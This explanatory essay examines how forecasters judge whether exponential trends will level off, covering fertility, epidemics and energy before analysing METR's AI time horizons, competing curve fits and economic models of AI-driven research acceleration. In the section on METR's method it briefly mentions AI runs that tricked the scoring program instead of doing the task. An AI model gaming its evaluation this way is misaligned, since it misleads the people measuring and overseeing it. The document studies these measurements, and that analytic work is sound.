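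Demographers at the United Nations (UN) have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off or recover. South Korea's fertility fell from 1.22 births per woman in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, and Finland's fell from 1.86 to 1.36. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares these figures with UN projections published between 2010 and 2017, which showed fertility rising in both countries. According to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*, the UN later accepted that fertility in South Korea, Italy and Japan would stay very low for years, and projected 30 million South Koreans in 2100. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* now gives the UN projection as 22 million, and even that figure assumes fertility will rebound from about 0.7 births per woman.

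*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the UN's statistical model, in which very low fertility moves back towards a long-term level. Demographers first estimated this movement from 21 countries where fertility had already recovered, 19 of them in Europe. Most recoveries did not last. Of 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40, but it has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those.

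The UN's overall record is better than these cases suggest. Do the Math mostly chose countries with the steepest falls, and a commenter replied that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where most future births will occur. Across all countries, Ciganda and colleagues found that the UN's model predicted fertility fifteen years ahead as accurately as their own neural network, which has no built-in assumption that fertility will recover.

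### Growth extended too far

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the spread, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. By that date the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000. Aid workers had opened more treatment beds and made burials safer, and people had become more careful, so the condition behind the estimate no longer held. The estimate may have helped bring about this response.

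Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spanish COVID-19 data from 1 to 29 March 2020. They estimated a 74 percent chance that the lockdown would only slow the growth in active cases, and a 26 percent chance that cases would peak. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.

Growth had been slowing before the peak, but in the model it slows whether or not the lockdown succeeds. If the lockdown is too weak, growth stays exponential at a slower rate, which for a while looks like the approach to a peak. More accurate data would not have removed this uncertainty. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data for an epidemic that the lockdown failed to stop, fitting the model to those data still gave a 3 percent chance that the lockdown had succeeded.

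Energy forecasters have also overestimated growth. In 1973 and 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast that the world would have 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350. Electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had expected, building reactors became more expensive, and utilities cancelled orders.

### How long a trend should last if nobody understands it

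Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that exponential trends don't necessarily end when somebody analyses them. His examples are the solar and fertility projections and Ge and colleagues' S-curve for AI. He chose them because they were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also offers a general rule.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand what produces the trend. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which is that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He imagines a walker who passes two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. If the walker knows nothing else about geysers, he should expect the more recently active one to erupt first.

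By this reasoning, Alexander gives a seven-year-old AI trend a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. To derive the figure, suppose that someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend is seven years old and ends within two more years, its whole life is less than nine years, so it is already more than 7/9 of the way through. The chance that a random moment falls that late is

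1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22 percent

In general, the chance that a trend of age a will end within s more years is s/(a + s). The chance reaches 50 percent when s equals a, so the median forecast for the seven-year-old trend is another seven years. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published similar reasoning in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and estimated a 50 percent chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

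Alexander notes that the 22 percent assumes a Pareto distribution of lifetimes, and says he doesn't know what this means for AI. In such a distribution, a trend that has lasted a years will last at least s more with probability (a/(a + s))^α, so a higher α makes long lives rarer. The 22 percent comes from an α of 1, which gives a median remaining lifetime of seven years but an infinite average, because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander words the law in terms of the average. For the average to be seven more years, α has to be 2, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 40 percent.

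The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions two dates for AI, 2017 and 2019, and other people could defend different ones. The table uses an α of 1 and counts from 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first "reasoning" models | 2 years | 50% |
| 2019, usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for OpenAI's GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
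| 2012, neural-network breakthrough in image labelling | 14 years | 13% |
| 1910, from which Kurzweil traces the doubling of computing power | 116 years | 2% |

Someone who already expects AI progress to continue can choose an early date, and someone who doubts it can choose a late one, because the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Lindy's law also fails when people notice a trend because of its success. Suppose 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, and one of them gets ten heads in a row. Lindy's law gives this run only a 17 percent chance of ending within the next two tosses. The true chance is 75 percent, as it is for any other run. The rule is right on average for runs picked at random moments, because it underestimates how much longer short runs will last and overestimates how much longer long ones will. But people ask how long AI's growth will last because it has already grown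 so much, so AI is not a random pick from the technologies of the past decade.

World population is a useful test of the rule. By 1960 its growth rate had been rising, with interruptions, for at least 260 years, so the rule gives a 3 percent chance that the rise would end within eight years. It ended in 1968. One miss doesn't refute a 3 percent estimate, but someone who had looked at how family size was changing in richer countries would have had good reason to put the chance higher.

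Lindy's law is most useful for answering people who expect a trend to bend soon but can't say why. Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape", and speeding up is also a change of shape, so the law doesn't show that the trend will keep its present pace.

### Measured limits and models of the inputs

Forecasters do better when they have information about the limit from outside the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their local population drops sharply from May each year, so the turning point was likely to come before May 2016. When the researchers fixed the turning point close to its actual date, their estimates of the final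 number of cases approached the estimate from the full data.

It also helps to measure more than one quantity. In another set of simulations, Karami and colleagues used the numbers of infectious and recovered people as well as the count of new cases, and could then estimate much more precisely how quickly people became infectious and how quickly they recovered. For solar power, a forecaster could have counted the factories under construction. Polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, was scarce in 2021, but PV Tech reported that large amounts of new supply would arrive in early 2022. Anyone who looked only at installations could have mistaken a temporary shortage for a lasting limit on growth.

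But a detailed model can have the wrong limit built in. The IEA and the UN both used elaborate models and were wrong about where their curves would bend. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think the IEA allowed too little for batteries and for fuels made with electricity, which would let energy systems use far more solar power. The UN assumed that very low fertility would recover. In both cases, comparing old projections with what happened would have exposed the error after a few years.

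Even a correct model may not give a precise forecast. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines small outbreaks that are bound to die out. The final size of these outbreaks depends so much on whom the first few patients meet that its standard deviation is larger than its average, unless infected people recover or go into isolation about 2.4 times as fast as they infect others. Such chance matters less for a quantity that is already large, such as the world's solar capacity.

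For AI, the easiest input to check is spending. Spending on data centres cannot keep doubling every year for long unless the economy speeds up, so a forecaster can estimate roughly when spending growth will slow without fitting a curve to AI capabilities. It is harder to estimate when the capabilities curve would bend, because capabilities also depend on new methods.

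## Whether measured AI capability is levelling off

Researchers can't tell from early data where a curve will level off, but they can check whether it has started to. For AI, most use METR's time horizons.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI systems. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled contractors who average about five years' relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

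An AI system then attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

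The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

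The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

### Faster doubling and a shortage of long tasks

In a March 2025 paper, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, for which it expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 AI systems. The table compares the doubling times from the old and new task sets.

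| Systems released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, whereas on an S-curve it would get longer. But part of the speed-up comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which steepened the line between them although neither system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

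METR estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the system fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, METR's chart could not have shown whether the best systems were improving faster or more slowly.

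METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from a task set that included some, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

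A rough check supports that pace. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January tasks. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. Those doublings took at most a year, so they averaged about four months or less each. The two sets of tasks differ, but only a very large difference could hide a plateau.

The human times are another possible source of error, because METR treats each one as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with uncertain human times, and also with people's failed attempts included. Some of these changes moved the horizons a lot, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, because an error that doubles every horizon moves the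 line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, so METR would be underestimating the latest systems and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

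### An S-curve fitted to fifteen systems

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve put the fastest growth on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve was typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

These figures depend heavily on measuring errors in minutes. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 173 minutes. A curve that gives it 190 minutes is 10 percent too high, and the squared error is 289. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only 0.09. The first error therefore counts about 3,200 times as much as the second, whereas if errors were measured in logarithms, the second would count about 600 times as much as the first.

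The S-curve scores well mainly because it closely fits the last few systems. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a 17-minute error is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. That uncertainty grows with the horizon, which is a good reason to measure errors as percentages or on a logarithmic scale.

The S-curve also had three adjustable parameters, while the exponential had two. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing the error in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential by minimizing the error in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are therefore not directly comparable.

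Later systems are a fairer test of the S-curve, which had a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' paper, with a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the old tasks. The lower bound of its confidence interval was 110 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound for that system, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

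Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves. One describes a system's base ability, which comes mostly from training on large amounts of text. The other describes "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which AI companies began to train for directly with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies them:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning boost)

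Suppose base ability and the boost from reasoning each double every year at first, and the boost is already large. The horizon then quadruples every year. When base ability flattens, the horizon only doubles every year, and when reasoning flattens too, it stops growing. Ge and colleagues think reasoning became the main source of growth just as gains in base ability were ending. They read METR's trend as a prediction that such breakthroughs will keep coming, and they see no guarantee of that.

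In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with two exponentials instead of two S-curves, which they take as support for the S-curves. But that version can nearly reproduce METR's single exponential, which had a squared error of 340, if the reasoning boost is made tiny. Most of the 2,875 must therefore come from the way they fitted the model, not from the exponential shape.

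The two-part model has not yet failed as clearly as the single S-curve. It predicts that the horizon will never reach four times its June 2026 level, because both parts would have reached at least half their ceilings by then. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass that limit in January 2027.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did not present either curve as a forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

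### Four shapes that fit the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Moss estimated each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, then tried four shapes for how ability grew over time. As on METR's scale, a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four shapes fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years.

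| Ability over time | Time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Superexponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the threshold for fully automated programming. The dates are averages, and the 95 percent intervals for the one-month dates extend at most a year in either direction. The 125-year dates are less certain, and the power law's interval runs from December 2028 to January 2033. With the straight line, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, which agrees with METR's estimate.

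Moss's S-curve is a more serious alternative to METR's trend than the first S-curve from Ge and colleagues. It applies to ability, so it has to fit early and late systems equally well instead of just the last few. The working week in the November results is well below the month that Moss's curve almost never reaches, so those results don't rule it out.

However, Moss found no sign that a slowdown had begun. The power law allows growth to either slow down or speed up, and the fitted curve leaned towards speeding up. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the one assumed at the start. Data up to December 2025 could not rule out either a ceiling or explosive growth.

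A METR researcher replied that most of these shapes would probably fit badly if Moss included the older systems, back to GPT-2. Moss added them and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a kink in the trend in about 2024.

The discussion also showed how uncertain the time horizon at 80 percent success is. METR's figure was 42 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss got 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The random-task figure is lower because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty, and at 80 percent success the harder ones lower the average success rate more than the easier ones raise it.

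A statistician who works with METR also considered randomly picked tasks, but got about twice METR's figures for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had mistaken bad time estimates for real differences in difficulty. He recalled that where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The dispute hardly affects the trend, but it matters a lot to an employer whether an AI can be trusted with five minutes of work or an hour and a half.

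### The second wave

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability: METR's horizons, Epoch's own index of many AI tests, an index of mathematics tests and a coding test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each candidate curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues used, which judged curves by the same data they had been fitted to.

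Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines on a logarithmic scale, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

None of Epoch AI's eight curves had a ceiling. Most could only be straight or bend upwards, although those made of two straight lines could have become less steep. The study is therefore good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but it doesn't show whether progress will reach a ceiling.

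A single straight line best fitted the results on WeirdML. An AI taking this test gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their systems for such conditions. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale in these fields because no person has to mark each attempt.

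Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning brought a second wave of progress, but they differ on how long it might last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, gives a reason to expect the wave to pass. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. A company can multiply that training without spending much more in total while it is a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

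A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year. By November 2026, then, the slowdown had not come.

### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

The same progress can look exponential, linear or S-shaped depending on what the vertical axis measures. Five hypothetical AI systems, each with a horizon four times the previous one's, illustrate this under METR's formula with β equal to 1.

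| System | Time horizon | Doublings since the first | Success at a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| B | 1 hour | 2 | 20% |
| C | 4 hours | 4 | 50% |
| D | 16 hours | 6 | 80% |
| E | 64 hours | 8 | 94% |

The second column grows exponentially, the third grows linearly, and the last follows an S-curve with its inflection point at system C. A company that only needs four-hour tasks done would see progress slow after C, while one with week-long projects would still have most of its gains ahead.

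Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of change. People who say that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new system is only a small step forward, are assuming such a scale. Test scores and time horizons are related to capability, but equal gains on either could reflect unequal gains in capability.

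Lewis's objection applies to claims about speed, but not to every claim about levelling off. If AI systems stopped improving at these tasks, all three columns in the table would go flat. Ge and colleagues' ceiling of four hours would have been a halt on any scale, and it did not happen. However, whether progress is slowing towards a distant ceiling can depend on the scale.

The scale also matters within METR's own data. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The AI systems of 2023 and 2024 were in this range, but the flat stretch probably did not create the acceleration. METR's method draws a straight line through it, which keeps the published horizons from jumping as systems cross it. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points were almost identical to METR's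 chart after rescaling. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, even though the minutes marked on its axis are misleading in the middle.

They warn that the ability needed for longer tasks could rise with task length in new flat or steep stretches. On a steep stretch, steady improvement in ability would look like a plateau in the horizon, and on a flat one it would look like a sudden leap. METR's longest tasks had been about 30 hours long, so the move to week-long tasks enters a range where nobody had tested this relationship. A sudden bend there would need checking before anyone attributed it to a change in the AI's ability.

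### Test tasks and real work

Most office work isn't scored by a program. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. It also found exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

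METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, AI systems had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six systems on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

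These results show that AI is worse at judgement than at coding. They don't show that it has stopped improving at judgement, because showing that would take measurements from at least two different times. The horizon for coding tasks was also only seconds long in 2019.

Naam has figures for real work from more than one date. In one comparison, he matched the AI systems on each side and found benchmark horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimated that the best system as of 1 September 2026 had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

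One of three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that he used the wrong measure. METR had not measured these horizons, so he extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score. METR's later results suggest that the extrapolations are too high. If a working week is the 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon should be four to six times shorter, or about 7 to 10 hours instead of 26.7. If the estimates for the matched systems are too high by the same factor, the gap shrinks from 33 or 41 times to between 8 and 15 times.

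Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known way to succeed, so few of them are impossible. Suppose 15 percent of a company's tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, an AI must then succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones. If β is 1, this makes its 80 percent horizon a quarter as long. The 15 percent figure is invented, but together with the first correction it would reduce the gap to a factor of between two and four.

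The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic has published less data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

The size of the gap is thus weak evidence against METR's chart. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon from June to October 2026 is harder to explain away. A constant share of impossible tasks can't account for it, because that would shorten every reading by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Staff might have given the AI harder tasks as they came to trust it, which would hold the figure down. Four months is also only about one doubling at METR's pace, so a few unusual projects could have caused the slowdown.

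The length of well-defined software tasks that AI can complete has not levelled off so far, and it has been doubling faster since 2023 than it did before. Scores on older tests are levelling off because they are close to 100 percent. The length of everyday work that AI can do reliably may be growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests, but the evidence for that is four months of data from one company.

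## Whether AI can feed back into its own growth

AI progress may have sped up partly because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. In Kremer's model of world population, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people, until falling birth rates broke the loop. AI could restart the loop if it can do research, because better AI would do more of the research that improves AI. For some time, this could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress would then be faster than exponential instead of levelling off in an S-curve.

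People often call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but some use the term for any technology that helps to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, uses a stricter idea, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up progress even if companies add no more researchers or computing power for training.

### When a loop speeds up

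Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = k·R^a / A^b

Here k sets the pace. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and with the constants merged into k, the formula becomes

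growth rate of A = k·A^(a − b)

The table gives one case of each kind. In all three, A takes 12 months to double for the first time.

| a | b | Growth rate when A doubles | Months for each of the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | rises 41% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | falls 29% | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. In the last, A eventually grows with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth but has no ceiling. A loop too weak to sustain itself therefore doesn't have to produce an S-curve.

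If people still do part of the research, doubling A less than doubles R, and a has to exceed b by some margin before growth accelerates.

### Estimates of research returns

Nobody can measure a and b separately, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. But if research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, the ratio a/b equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. A loop in which AI does all the research accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

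In Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law, transistor counts doubled 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, a ratio of about 5. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of this ratio for software:

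| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a loop that slows down.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single ratio is misleading. It implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks.

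In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated the return on efficiency by combining four measures of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. They imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two continuous growth rates is 1.07, barely enough to sustain the feedback loop.

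For capability, he used METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its test tasks. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do. Counting only the part of horizon growth that came from better software, he got a ratio of 3.45, well above what the loop needs.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are so uncertain and come from past AI development. He has greater confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower ratio in 80 percent of the combinations.

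The capability estimate depends on a doubtful step, because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems and their lengths may differ a lot from those of the tasks researchers do in a year. However, even the lowest value Tadepalli considers for this input gives a capability ratio of about 1.4 if the other inputs stay at their central values.

In his simulations, uncertainty about how fast time horizons are growing has almost no effect on the answer. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving matters far more. No combination produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of his range, but 85 percent did when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

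Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They tried two models of how labour and computing combine in research. One implied that labour can largely replace computing, and the other that extra labour, including that of AI researchers, is nearly useless without more computing.

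### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has looked for signs of this feedback loop at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

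Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

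When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try many more.

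Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates could be some of the best evidence on whether the loop can sustain itself. Tadepalli calculates that knowing efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined.

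METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have caught up by adopting a training method that OpenAI already used.

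This fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present speed-up are redacted. Data from 2027 would help separate the two explanations. If a change in training caused the speed-up, Anthropic should continue at its new pace, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the pace rise further.

Even if METR is right about the cause, its findings don't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. A fair test would hold staff and computing power fixed, but AI companies have kept adding both.

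### Naam's case against an explosion

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop is much too weak to run away. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

He argues that real research is harder than test tasks, so automated research will lag behind test scores. He also thinks that impressive gains in coding bring much smaller gains in AI progress. Companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and they may need better AI just to stop that pace from falling. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

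METR's assessment, which included models that Anthropic used internally but had not released, is the best reply to that last point. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could still support the view that capability jumped once with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models make that view untenable.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the reply by working out what it implies if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone speeds up the search by only about 41 percent, so a two-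 to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge their own productivity, but the two figures are close.

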